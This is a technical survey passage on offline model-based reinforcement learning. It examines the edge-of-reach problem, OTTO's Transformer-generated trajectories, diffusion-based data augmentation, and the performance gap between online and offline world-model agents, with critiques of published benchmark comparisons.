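The methods so far assume that a better simulator would reduce the problem. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by replacing the learned simulator with the real environment and changing nothing else. Uncertainty penalties then become zero because there is no error left to estimate. The table compares MOBILE, the strongest penalty-based method they tested, with their own, RAVL.

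| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, real environment | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

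On Hopper and Walker2D, perfect predictions often made MOBILE fail. Sims and colleagues blame the short roll-outs. The agent updates its values by

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

so it needs a value for the next state $s'$. Suppose every roll-out starts from a recorded state and stops after $k=5$ steps. Some states may be reachable in exactly five steps but, under any policy, never sooner. They appear in the training data as $s'$ but never as $s$, so the agent uses their values without ever training them. If such an "edge-of-reach" value is too high by $\varepsilon$, it raises the value five steps earlier by $\gamma^5\varepsilon$, or 95% of the error at $\gamma=0.99$. The policy then heads for these states, which spreads the error further.

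This explains why estimated values on a Walker2D dataset rose above $10^{10}$, which simulator errors cannot explain. The simulator's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the real ones, and would have had to be around $10^8$ per step to produce such values. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, correcting the values of just 0.4% of states restored learning.

RAVL drops the uncertainty penalty. Instead, it trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The estimates tend to differ for states the networks haven't been trained on, so taking the minimum lowers the values of those states.

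Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties work mostly by accident, since the simulator tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge states also lie. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the edge problem exists. MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.49. On a benchmark with images, RAVL did better with an uncertainty penalty than without one. The RWM-U policies trained with a weak penalty earned high simulated *rewards* before failing on the real dynamics, as expected if they were exploiting the simulator. Both simulator exploitation and the edge problem are real, and the edge problem may well be the larger one on the standard D4RL robots, where simulators are accurate over a few steps.

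### What this means for longer horizons

Longer roll-outs leave fewer states that the policy can reach only at the last step, and a roll-out that runs to the end of the episode leaves none. They also reduce how much of an error in the final value reaches the start of the roll-out, from 95% over five steps to 37% over 100. But they let the simulator's own errors compound for longer. In the ADM-v2 experiments, moving to full episodes roughly halved the one-step ensemble's average score, while ADM-v2 itself did well. Lengthening roll-outs therefore helps only if the simulator stays accurate for that long. Improving the simulator while keeping roll-outs short can make a penalty-based method worse.

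RT generates steps backwards, so each one leads either to a recorded state or to a generated state that has its own next step. The agent therefore has training data for the state that follows each generated step, without needing long roll-outs. It may still lack data for the action its policy would choose there, and the generated steps themselves may be impossible.

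## Offline learning: generating long trajectories by perturbing recorded actions

OTTO replays the actions from part of a recorded episode in the simulator, with a little noise added to each, and adds the resulting trajectory to the dataset. As with RT, an ordinary offline algorithm then learns from the enlarged dataset. In MOPO and COMBO, by contrast, the policy being trained chooses the actions during a roll-out.

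Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes 50-step roll-outs reliable enough to use, and that roll-outs of this length improve generalisation more than the much shorter ones used by earlier methods. On Hopper, 50 steps cover 0.4 seconds of movement, or 5% of a full episode.

### Four models from one training run

OTTO has four state models and four reward models. Each set of four comes from a single training run, in which the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) repeatedly falls and jumps back up. After a warm-up of 100,000 updates, the rate after $n$ further updates is

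$$\alpha=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{n \bmod C}{C}\right)\right],\qquad \alpha_0=10^{-4},\quad C=500{,}000.$$

The learning rate is half of $\alpha_0$ after 250,000 updates and almost zero after 500,000. At that point the program saves a copy of the network and sets the rate back to $\alpha_0$ so the network can move to a different solution. Four cycles produce four copies, and OTTO averages their predictions.

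Zhao and colleagues say this takes less computation than training four networks separately, but that depends on how long the separate networks would need. The 2024 version of OTTO trained each network for 500,000 updates. Four separate runs of that length would take 2 million updates, slightly fewer than the 2.1 million in the cyclic run. The copies are also less independent than separately trained networks, because each starts from the previous one and can inherit its mistakes. If they share a mistake, their disagreement will understate the error. The paper doesn't compare the two kinds of ensemble.

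### Replaying a recorded segment

OTTO generates a trajectory as follows:

1. Pick a recorded segment of 50 steps and start from its first state.
2. Take the recorded action $a_t$ and add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each dimension. The main experiments use $\epsilon=0.02$ or $0.1$, on a scale where Hopper's torques run from −1 to 1.
3. Predict the reward and the next state.
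4. Continue from the predicted state with the next recorded action and new noise, until the segment ends.
5. Lower the predicted rewards according to how much the models disagree.

The generated data amount to 5% to 20% of the original dataset. There are three ways to pick segments. *Random* uses a random starting point in each episode. *Top-N* cuts all episodes into 50-step segments and takes those with the highest total reward. With a million-step dataset and 10% new data, it takes the top 2,000 of 20,000 segments. *Softmax* picks each segment with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The published description includes no scaling of the rewards before this step. Without scaling, a segment with a total reward of 150 would be about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with 140, so Softmax would repeatedly pick the same few segments.

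Because the actions are fixed in advance, they can't exploit simulator errors, but they also can't adapt to what happens in the simulation. If the noise tips Hopper's torso forward at step 10, the action at step 11 is still the one that suited an upright torso, whereas the original policy would have corrected the tilt.

Long segments also reduce the edge-of-reach problem, an advantage that Zhao and colleagues don't discuss. In a 50-step segment, only the last simulated state lacks a next step in the data, whereas every simulated state would lack one if OTTO generated single steps.

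### A reward correction that hardly depends on the amount of uncertainty

OTTO replaces the predicted reward $\hat r_t$ with

$$r^*_t=(1-w_t)(\hat r_t-\sigma^r_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\sigma^s_{t+1}/0.7)}{\sum_{i}\exp(\sigma^s_{i+1}/0.7)},$$

where $\sigma^r_t$ is the standard deviation of the four reward predictions, $\sigma^s_{t+1}$ is that of the four predictions of the next state, and the sum runs over the segment. Take a segment of only three steps, with $\hat r=1$ and $\sigma^r=0.1$ throughout:

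| State disagreement $\sigma^s$ | Weight $w$ | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The step with the most disagreement loses the most reward, as intended. But the weights always add up to one, so they measure only how uncertain a step is compared with the rest of its segment. If $\sigma^s$ were the same at all three steps, whether 0.01 or 10, every weight would be 1/3 and every corrected reward 0.6. A segment in which the simulator is highly uncertain at every step therefore gets no extra penalty from the state term.

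This term is also weak over 50 steps, because the average weight is 1/50, which makes the average deduction 2%. If one step has a $\sigma^s$ of 0.70 and the other 49 have 0.07, the uncertain step loses 4.8% of its reward and the others lose 1.9% each. The uncertain step would need a $\sigma^s$ of about 2.8 to lose half its reward. Most of the correction may therefore come from subtracting $\sigma^r$.

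The correction has a different problem when rewards are negative. If $\hat r-\sigma^r=-1$ at all three steps in the table, the corrected rewards are −0.78, −0.76 and −0.46, so the least reliable step gets the highest reward. Hopper's rewards are mostly positive, but HalfCheetah's are negative when it runs backwards. For AntMaze, *RAMBO-RL* (2022) describes a common practice of subtracting 1 from every reward, which makes nearly all of them −1. If OTTO's correction were applied after that subtraction, it would raise most of the rewards it is meant to lower. Subtracting a multiple of $\sigma^s$, as MOPO does with its own uncertainty estimate, would avoid both problems.

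### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested OTTO with the offline algorithms IQL, TD3+BC, CQL and Decision Transformer. IQL learns values without evaluating actions missing from the data, TD3+BC combines value learning with imitation of the recorded actions, and CQL lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions. The tests used nine D4RL datasets, three each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" from the experience collected while training it, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of half-trained and expert policies.

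| Algorithm | Recorded data only | With OTTO | Gain | Hopper's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 80.0 | 85.1 | 5.1 | 81% |
| TD3+BC | 77.8 | 82.5 | 4.7 | 73% |
| Decision Transformer | 73.1 | 79.1 | 6.0 | 61% |
| CQL | 77.5 | 81.4 | 3.9 | 46% |

The score rose in all 36 combinations of dataset and algorithm, though outside Hopper the gain was often only a point or two. The largest gains with IQL and TD3+BC were on Hopper's medium dataset, where IQL's score rose from 61.2 to 78.6.

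These results use settings chosen separately for each dataset from 24 combinations of three ways to pick segments, two noise levels and four amounts of new data. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they chose by testing policies in the real environment. If they did, part of the gain is luck. On Hopper's medium dataset, IQL's scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so if all 24 settings were equally good and each was averaged over five runs, the best would look about 4 points better than it was, which can't explain a gain of 17. Using Softmax for every dataset still gave IQL an average of 84.8.

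On AntMaze, OTTO raised IQL's average from 56.6 to 58.9 and TD3+BC's from 22.3 to 25.3. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that OTTO can generate trajectories from different starting points to the goal, which these mazes require. The evidence is weak, because most of TD3+BC's gain came from one small maze, where its score rose from 40.5 to 53.3, and it still scored zero in both large mazes. OTTO also has no mechanism for connecting two recorded routes, since each generated trajectory starts on one route and repeats that route's actions almost exactly.

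### What the Transformer contributes

The ablations use IQL and the same nine datasets.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 80.0 |
| One state model and one reward model | 79.5 |
| Four of each, no reward correction | 82.7 |
| Full method | 85.1 |

The individual scores in the second row actually average 79.0. Either way, a single pair of Transformers did not help IQL. The pair's results varied widely on three of the datasets, so the small drop below 80 could be due to chance. The ensemble was clearly better, probably because averaging four predictions cancels some of their errors.

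Almost half of the correction's benefit came from HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset. There the uncorrected data lowered IQL's score from 92.1 to 84.2, and the correction raised it to 93.8. On the other eight datasets, the correction added between 0.7 and 3.5 points. No experiment tests the subtraction of $\sigma^r$ and the state weights separately.

The 2024 version of OTTO suggests that a single pair of Transformers can be enough, though how much it helps depends on the algorithm that learns from its data. This version used one state model and one reward model, each with three layers instead of ten, and had no correction. Zhao and colleagues reported that it raised Decision Transformer's average from 73.1 to 78.8. The 2025 version raised the same baseline to 79.1, so the larger networks, the ensemble and the correction together added only 0.3 points. CQL and BCQ, another offline algorithm,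 gained less from the 2024 version, improving by 2 to 3 points.

Neither version shows that the simulator needs to be a Transformer. Testing this would require running an ensemble of feedforward networks through the same procedure, with the same segments and noise. Zhao and colleagues instead compared OTTO's trajectories with MOPO's, and found that real rewards fell quickly after about five steps in MOPO's trajectories but stayed roughly level in OTTO's. But a policy chose MOPO's actions, while OTTO's were nearly identical to recorded actions that were known to work. That difference could produce the gap in rewards even if the two simulators were equally accurate.

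The 2024 experiments support the claim that accuracy matters. OTTO helped least on HalfCheetah, where the simulator made larger errors than on the other two robots. The experiments also included a fourth strategy for generating data, BeamSearch, which tries ten perturbations at each step and keeps the ten trajectories with the highest predicted rewards. With Decision Transformer, BeamSearch had the lowest average of the four strategies, 83.5 compared with 84.4 for Random, although all four beat the 80.4 from recorded data alone. These averages include three expert datasets. Selecting for high predicted reward also widened the gap between predicted and real rewards, as expected, because it favours overestimates. The 2025 version dropped BeamSearch.

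### How far OTTO moves from the data

With $\epsilon=0.1$, each of Hopper's torques stays within 0.1 of its recorded value. If Hopper always corrects a forward tilt with the same torque in the data, OTTO will try slightly stronger and weaker torques, but never the opposite one.

The small changes mostly cancel out over 50 steps because the noise is independent. Adding 0.1 to a torque at every step would give a total change of 5, while the sum of 50 random changes between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.41. Larger departures happen mainly where the physics amplifies small differences, such as when the robot is losing its balance. Simulator errors also grow fastest in these situations.

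Reaching new actions can't be the main reason for OTTO's gain, because small amounts of noise already produce much of it and more noise doesn't reliably add to it. With IQL, Zhao and colleagues found practically the same average score for $\epsilon=0.02$ (84.6) and $\epsilon=0.1$ (84.7), while $\epsilon=0.5$ gave 78.8, less than the recorded data alone. On Hopper's medium dataset, noise of 0.02 gave 76.7, up from 61.2, which is most of the improvement, even though the actions at that level are almost copies of the recorded ones.

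The choice of good segments isn't the main reason either, since random segments gave IQL an average of 83.5, compared with 83.4 for Top-N and 84.8 for Softmax. The generated data may instead regularise the value networks, keeping them from fitting the recorded steps too closely. Two simple controls would help settle this. One would duplicate the selected segments in the dataset, and the other would add noise to the actions but keep the recorded next states and rewards. If either performed as well as OTTO, the simulator would be unnecessary.

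Larger perturbations can help when the data are varied, but the result depends on the algorithm. In the 2024 experiments, Decision Transformer scored 76.0 on Walker2D's medium-replay dataset with noise of 0.5, compared with 74.4 with noise of 0.1 and 70.2 without generated data. IQL's score on the same dataset fell from 86.2 to 73.9 with noise of 0.5. The simulator's errors on this dataset were about the same at all three noise levels, whereas on the expert dataset they were clearly larger at 0.5.

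A direct test of generalisation would require the agent to do something the data don't demonstrate. Yu and colleagues gave COMBO recordings from policies rewarded for opening a door, then changed the reward so that the robot arm had to close it. COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, MOPO 65.8% and CQL 36.7%. The OTTO experiments include no task of this kind.

### Baselines that change the ranking

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their long trajectories improve generalisation more than short roll-outs. Their evidence is that, with OTTO, IQL and TD3+BC beat COMBO's average of 82.0 and all four algorithms beat MOPO's 42.1. However, they took the COMBO and MOPO averages from the original papers, which used an older version of the D4RL datasets. OTTO uses the newer version, which *RAMBO-RL* notes contains better-performing data. *VIPO* (2025) lists scores on the newer version, including scores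 for a retrained MOPO. The averages below cover OTTO's nine datasets.

| Method | Dataset version | Average | Hopper, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO, original paper | Old | 42.1 | 28.0 |
| COMBO, original paper | Old | 82.0 | 97.2 |
| MOPO, retrained | New | 85.2 | 62.8 |
| IQL with OTTO | New | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| MOBILE | New | 96.7 | 106.6 |
| MOBILE with VIPO's simulator | New | 100.8 | 107.7 |

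On the same version of the data, MOPO does as well on average as IQL with OTTO, and MOBILE does much better. On Hopper's medium dataset, for example, MOBILE scores 106.6 and OTTO scores 78.6. COMBO's 97.2 on that dataset isn't directly comparable with OTTO's score. VIPO improves on MOBILE by also training the simulator to match value estimates made directly from the dataset. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOPO gets its best results from short roll-outs. OTTO's results therefore don't show that 50-step roll-outs are better than short ones.

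CQL's baseline score also changed between the two versions of OTTO. Without generated data, CQL averaged 88.3 in the 2024 version and 77.5 in the 2025 version, and its score on Hopper's medium dataset fell from 95.9 to 58.6. The 2025 figures are closer to those in other papers, since VIPO's list also gives CQL an average of 77.5. For the 2025 experiments, Zhao and colleagues took CQL from CORL, a public code library, which may explain the change. The difference of almost 11 points between the two averages is about twice the average gain from OTTO, so the gains within each version are more trustworthy than comparisons across papers.

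### BooT: regenerating only the last step

Before OTTO, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also added data from a Transformer simulator. In *Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they used a Trajectory Transformer to extend its own training data. Their method, BooT, deletes the end of a recorded ten-step sequence and has the model generate a new ending, including the actions. It then keeps the new sequences with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, and trains the same model on them.

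BooT raised the Trajectory Transformer's average score over the nine datasets from 70.1 to 81.9. Wang and colleagues included controls that OTTO lacks. Giving the model the same amount of extra training on recorded data gave an average of 69.4, and adding random noise to the recorded states gave 71.1. The generated data therefore seem to matter, although scores varied a great deal between runs.

In BooT's tests of sequence length, regenerating a single step worked best. These tests used a faster way of generating data that always conditions on the recorded tokens. Zhao and colleagues count the short length as a weakness of BooT, but BooT's gain of almost 12 points is over twice OTTO's. This shows that generated data can help a lot without a long roll-out, though it doesn't prove that one step is better than 50, because the baselines and learning algorithms differ.

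Wang and colleagues also compared the generated sequences with real trajectories collected while testing the trained model. The average distance from the real trajectories was 14.8 for BooT's data and 20.0 for noisy copies of the recordings. They conclude that BooT's data are more consistent with the real environment. But the trained model also chose the actions in those tests, so some of the similarity may reflect which actions it tends to choose rather than how the environment behaves.

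### SER and DiffStitch: generating data with diffusion models

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Experience Replay*, use a diffusion model to generate individual steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Their method, SER (also called SynthER), generates the action along with the rest of the step, so it can't predict the result of a chosen action as a usual environment simulator would. When they trained on 5 million generated steps instead of the recorded data, IQL's average score over twelve D4RL robot datasets changed from 62.1 to 63.7 and TD3+BC's from 59.0 to 60.0, so the generated data were about as good as the originals.

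SER helped more when data were scarce. With only 3% of Walker2D's medium-expert data, SER came close to the full-dataset score. Li, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffStitch*, got the opposite result on other robots. With 20% of Hopper's medium-replay data, IQL scored 51 without SER and 13 with it.

DiffStitch, their own method, does what OTTO can't do and builds a connection from a poor trajectory to a good one:

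1. A diffusion model imagines up to 99 states that could follow the end of the poor trajectory. The one most similar to the start of the good trajectory gives the number of steps needed.
2. The diffusion model fills in that many steps with states that lead from one trajectory to the other.
3. A second network infers the action between each pair of neighbouring states, and a third predicts the rewards.
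4. A simulator predicts the next state for each of these actions. If a prediction is too far from the generated state, the program discards the connection.

Zhao and colleagues say OTTO outperforms SER and DiffStitch because those methods don't evaluate or correct their data. This is wrong about DiffStitch, which evaluates its data in the last step. Removing that step lowered the score in every case that Li and colleagues tested on Hopper. However, the simulator used for this check learns from the same recordings, so the check may accept an impossible connection in a region that they don't cover.

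The comparison also uses scores for SER and DiffStitch that match those in the DiffStitch paper, where the baselines differ from OTTO's. Measured against their own baselines, the gains over the nine datasets are closer together:

| Method | IQL | TD3+BC | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SER | +3.6 | +0.4 | – |
| DiffStitch | +4.3 | +4.8 | +3.0 |
| OTTO | +5.1 | +4.7 | +6.0 |

Most of OTTO's gain with IQL comes from Hopper, so the table shows Hopper's three datasets separately. Each cell gives IQL's score before and after adding the generated data.

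| Hopper dataset | SER | DiffStitch | OTTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 98.7 → 110.4 | 98.7 → 110.9 | 102.0 → 113.4 |
| Medium-replay | 91.4 → 102.4 | 91.4 → 102.1 | 94.3 → 102.4 |
| Medium | 65.9 → 66.6 | 65.9 → 71.0 | 61.2 → 78.6 |

On two of the datasets, single steps, connections between trajectories and perturbed replays improved the score by about the same amount, so those gains probably have little to do with long roll-outs. The best evidence for OTTO comes from Hopper's medium dataset, where it also beat DiffStitch by about 14 points with both TD3+BC and Decision Transformer.

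More recent methods also connect trajectories. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) generates one future and one past from the same state and joins them. *ASTRO* (2025) criticises earlier methods for generating data that either stays too close to the recorded behaviour or breaks the rules of the environment. Its planner adjusts the connecting actions using the gap between the states they lead to and the target states.

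## What changes when the same kind of simulator is trained online or offline

OTTO and the Atari agents differ in their data, algorithms and benchmarks, so we can't isolate the effect of offline training by comparing their results. Chen, Shi and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in their 2025 study of 31 environments. They used one algorithm, DreamerV3, for every agent, and gave the offline agents the data that an online agent had collected.

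### One algorithm and one set of records

The environments are 18 control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and five simplified Atari games from MinAtar. The *active* agent learns online for a million steps. The *passive* agent has all of the active agent's recorded experience from the start and collects none of its own. The *tandem* agent trains on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and differs only in its random starting weights. If the data alone determined the result, the tandem agent would do as well as the active one.

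In most tasks the offline agents did worse, especially the tandem agents. In a maze where a ball has to reach a goal, only the active agent succeeded. The places on its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the recorded data, compared with 54.5 times for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. The offline policies had moved into parts of the maze that the data barely covered.

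Chen, Shi and colleagues then gave a tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's simulator at every update. The tandem agent nearly matched the active agent on a hopping task but still did much worse on a task with a four-legged runner. New policies trained in the active agent's final, frozen simulator also did worse than the active agent, to varying degrees. So a better simulator can't fully explain the active agent's success. The active agent's data had corrected the simulator where that agent's own policy went wrong, while a policy with different starting weights goes wrong in other places.

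The passive agent was not always worse. It sometimes learned faster at first because it had good trajectories from the start, and in the MinAtar version of Space Invaders it needed no further help. The study used no uncertainty penalty or other offline safeguard, so it measures how much performance an online method loses when it stops receiving new data. A well-designed offline method would probably lose less.

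DreamerV3's simulator is recurrent, but Lu and colleagues found a similar frozen-simulator result with Transformers. In their Atari experiments, new policies trained in the final TWISTER and STORM simulators also did far worse than the original ones. The size of the effect may differ between architectures, and running the active, passive and tandem agents with TWISTER would measure it for a Transformer.

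### How a policy leaves the data

The decline begins when the policy becomes more likely to choose an action whose value the simulator overestimates, as with the Hopper lunge that was missing from the recorded data. The value network learns from the same simulated roll-outs, so it overestimates the action too.

In the real environment, the action then leads to a state that isn't in the data. DreamerV3's policy takes the simulator's internal state as its input, so that input can also be wrong when the state is unfamiliar. At one point in the maze, the passive agent's simulator showed the ball near the goal while the real ball was far away. The policy's next action was therefore likely to be wrong too, and to lead to an even less familiar state. OTTO avoids this second problem because its final policy doesn't use the simulator when it acts.

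The value estimates fit this account. In the tasks that Chen, Shi and colleagues examined, the offline agents predicted high returns from the start of episodes that earned little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *WHALE*, separate the two sources of such a gap:

$$|\hat V^\pi-V^\pi|\;\le\;2r_{\max}H^2\Big(\sqrt{2\ell}+L\,W(d_\pi,d_{\mathcal D})\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the simulator's average error on the recorded distribution, measured as a KL divergence, and $W$ is the distance between the trajectories of the new policy and the recorded ones. $L$ limits how fast the error grows with that distance. More data from the same behaviour policy can reduce $\ell$ but does not change $W$. Online learning reduces both, since the newest data come from the current policy or a recent version of it. The factor $H^2$ makes the bound too loose to predict actual errors.

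### Learning the expert's habits

Passive agents can learn less from expert recordings than from more varied data, even though expert recordings show how to succeed. Chen, Shi and colleagues trained passive agents only on the second half of the active agent's experience, when it was already good at the task. These agents generally did even worse than those trained on the same amount of data drawn from both early and late experience.

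*AnyGoal* gives a reason. If the behaviour policy is $\pi$, the records show transitions with the distribution

$$T^\pi(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da .$$

When an expert almost always takes the same action in a state, a simulator can fit the records by learning $T^\pi$ and ignoring the action in its input. The AnyGoal team checked for this by replacing recorded actions with others and measuring how much the predictions changed. They changed less where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. These smaller changes alone don't prove the predictions wrong, but the team also tested simulators on new tasks built from familiar states and actions. Even with exact states instead of images, the prediction errors of Transformers and another type of model often rose 10- to 1,000-fold on tasks that involved pushing or grasping. On tasks with free movement, the errors rose far less or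 fell.

A simulator trained on expert data can sometimes learn to respond to actions if the dataset is large enough. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compares simulators of a small grid world trained on 150 and 300,000 expert trajectories. The simulator trained on 150 reproduced the expert's usual movements whatever action it received, while the one trained on 300,000 responded almost perfectly to every action. Rare deviations by the expert may explain the difference. If the expert took an unusual action in one of every 1,000 visits to a state, and each trajectory visited that state once, the small dataset would probably contain no examples of the action and the large one about 300. If the expert never deviated, a dataset of any size would contain no such examples.

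### Equal validation error, unequal simulators

Suppose 99% of recorded steps show a usual action and 1% an unusual one. Simulator A has a mean squared error of 0.01 on both. Simulator B is perfect on the usual action and has an error of 1 on the unusual one. Their validation errors on held-out records are equal:

| | Usual action | Unusual action | Recorded mix (99:1) | New policy (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
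| Simulator A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Simulator B | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

For a policy that takes the unusual action half the time, B's error is 50 times A's. An online agent that started to prefer the unusual action would collect the examples that B needs. Offline, the validation error gives no reason to choose A.

Even low error on the relevant trajectories doesn't guarantee a useful simulator. In one AnyGoal task, an agent moves between two rooms along a new route. Simulators that learned from images predicted this route more accurately than the original ones, yet planning with them became less successful. The learned representation may have distorted the distances the planner uses to judge progress toward the goal.

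In MinAtar's version of Freeway, Chen, Shi and colleagues found that a passive agent had low simulator error but a poor score. They suggest this happens because a collision immediately returns the player to a familiar starting state, so the unfamiliar states that led to it add little to the average error.

A policy's success rate also doesn't fully predict how useful its data will be for training. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) compared two versions of a robot policy with similar success rates. The earlier version solved more starting positions when given 32 attempts at each. Value networks trained with the earlier version's attempts correctly ranked 58.9% of action pairs on one task and 53.4% on another, compared with 54.7% and 52.1% for the later version. Guessing would give 50%, so the benefit was small.

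### Exploration data and a little practice

To collect more varied data, Chen, Shi and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching states where an ensemble of models disagreed:

$$r=w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}\,r_{\text{disagreement}},\qquad w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}=1 .$$

Offline methods often subtract ensemble disagreement from the reward. Here it is added as a bonus, because an agent that can still collect data should go where the simulator is uncertain.

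With data from pure exploration ($w_{\text{expl}}=1$), passive agents generally did better than the task policy that the exploring agent trained as it explored. They matched an ordinary active agent on some tasks but scored much lower on the hardest ones, probably because most of the data had little to do with the task. A mix of task and exploration rewards worked better on those hard tasks. The exploration weight needs tuning, since the best value was 0.5 for the four-legged runner and 0.9 for both the maze and a pick-and-place task.

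The other remedy was to have the passive agent collect 2,000 steps with its current policy at regular intervals and add them to the dataset. When these steps came to 10% of the original data, the agent generally performed as well as the active agent. Adding only 1% made training unstable on some tasks, and the agent sometimes performed worse than with no new data.

An adaptive version collected data only when the simulator's error on the policy's latest real episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on recorded ones. It performed about as well with an average of 5.67% new data, ranging from none on two tasks to 20.3% on another. But this percentage excludes the real episodes needed for the test itself. The agent ran four 500-step episodes every 5,000 steps, which comes to 400,000 real steps over the whole run, about seven times the average amount of data it added. Testing less often would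 require fewer real steps, and Chen, Shi and colleagues leave a fully offline test to future work.

The same remedy helps when a planner, rather than a trained policy, chooses the actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimising a sequence of actions pushes a simulator away from its expert data, and proposes retraining the simulator on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories. *OnlineWM* (2026) reports that online training made generated video respond better to actions than offline training did.

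### Describing the policy to the simulator

If no new data are available, a simulator can still try to adapt to the policy that is using it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable*, add a recurrent network that turns the earlier steps of a trajectory into a vector $z_t$ describing the policy. The simulator receives $z_t$ along with the state and action, and training minimises

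$$-\log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z_t)\;-\;\lambda\log p(a_t\mid s_t,z_t).$$

The second term trains $z_t$ to help predict what the policy will do next.

A network of limited size can't be equally accurate everywhere, so $z_t$ helps by letting it specialise in the region that the current policy visits, even though the real transition function doesn't depend on how the action was chosen. In tests on HalfCheetah with 11 policies absent from the training data, the policy-conditioned simulator estimated returns more accurately than an ordinary one. Its advantage grew with the variety of the training data.

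Part of the benefit comes simply from having a memory. The table gives the average error in estimated returns, relative to their range, on the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D.

| Simulator | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, without memory | 0.51 |
| Ordinary, with recurrent memory | 0.37 |
| Policy-conditioned, without the action-prediction term | 0.36 |
| Policy-conditioned, full version | 0.21 |

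Memory accounts for almost half of the improvement, and explicitly learning to recognise the policy accounts for most of the rest. A Transformer simulator already sees past actions, so it most resembles the second row. It could benefit from a term that predicts actions, like the one in the Trajectory Transformer, which OTTO's simulator lacks.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also used their simulator to choose among the last 20 versions of a policy trained with MOPO. On a scale where 0% is the average version and 100% is the best, choosing with their simulator scored 72%. Taking the last version scored 30%, and choosing with an ordinary simulator scored lower still. This use of a simulator is helpful offline because it needs no further trials.

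WHALE applies the idea to a Transformer that predicts video. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 60,000 trajectories from 20 Meta-World tasks. Giving the model a description of the policy lowered the error in estimated returns by 18%, from 11.8 to 9.7, and the regret from choosing the wrong action sequences by 22%. The smaller gain is consistent with the Transformer already inferring something about the policy from its history, though the tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

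On HalfCheetah, the benefit of adaptation grew as the new policy became less like a recorded one, then shrank as the difference increased further. A description of the policy could also be a misleading sign of competence, as a late step number can.

### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a large-scale test of offline learning with a Transformer simulator. The data are 2,541 hours (about 183 million frames) of Minecraft played by paid contractors. The goal is to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

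The agent first trains a simulator with 1.6 billion parameters on the recordings, using a separate network to compress the images. It then learns to predict rewards and to imitate the players. Finally, it freezes the Transformer and improves the policy through simulated practice. During this last stage, the loss includes the penalty

$$0.3\times\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{imitation}}(a\mid s)\big],$$

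averaged over the simulated states. If the policy always takes an action to which the imitation policy gives a probability of 1%, the KL term is $\ln 100\approx4.6$. If the two policies agree, it is zero.

Half of the imitation data consist of sequences in which a player completed a relevant task. Hafner and colleagues don't train the simulator's predictions on this half, because the simulator would then predict success too often. They also hide the current task from the simulator, so that it can't use the player's goal to guess what happens next. Policy conditioning does almost the opposite, giving the simulator extra information about the player's behaviour. Both approaches aim at accurate predictions for a new policy, but Hafner and colleagues were more worried that the simulator would learn shortcuts.

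Dreamer 4's agent played 1,000 one-hour test episodes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Because that is only seven episodes, the true rate for diamonds could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The best imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Simulated practice also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with larger gains for harder items. An offline agent can therefore go beyond the behaviour it imitates, although this one rarely completed the whole task.

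For comparison, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every online DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft discovered diamonds within 100 million real steps. The comparison doesn't show how much online interaction contributed, because the two agents use different simulators and because finding a diamond at some point during training is easier than finding one in a given episode.

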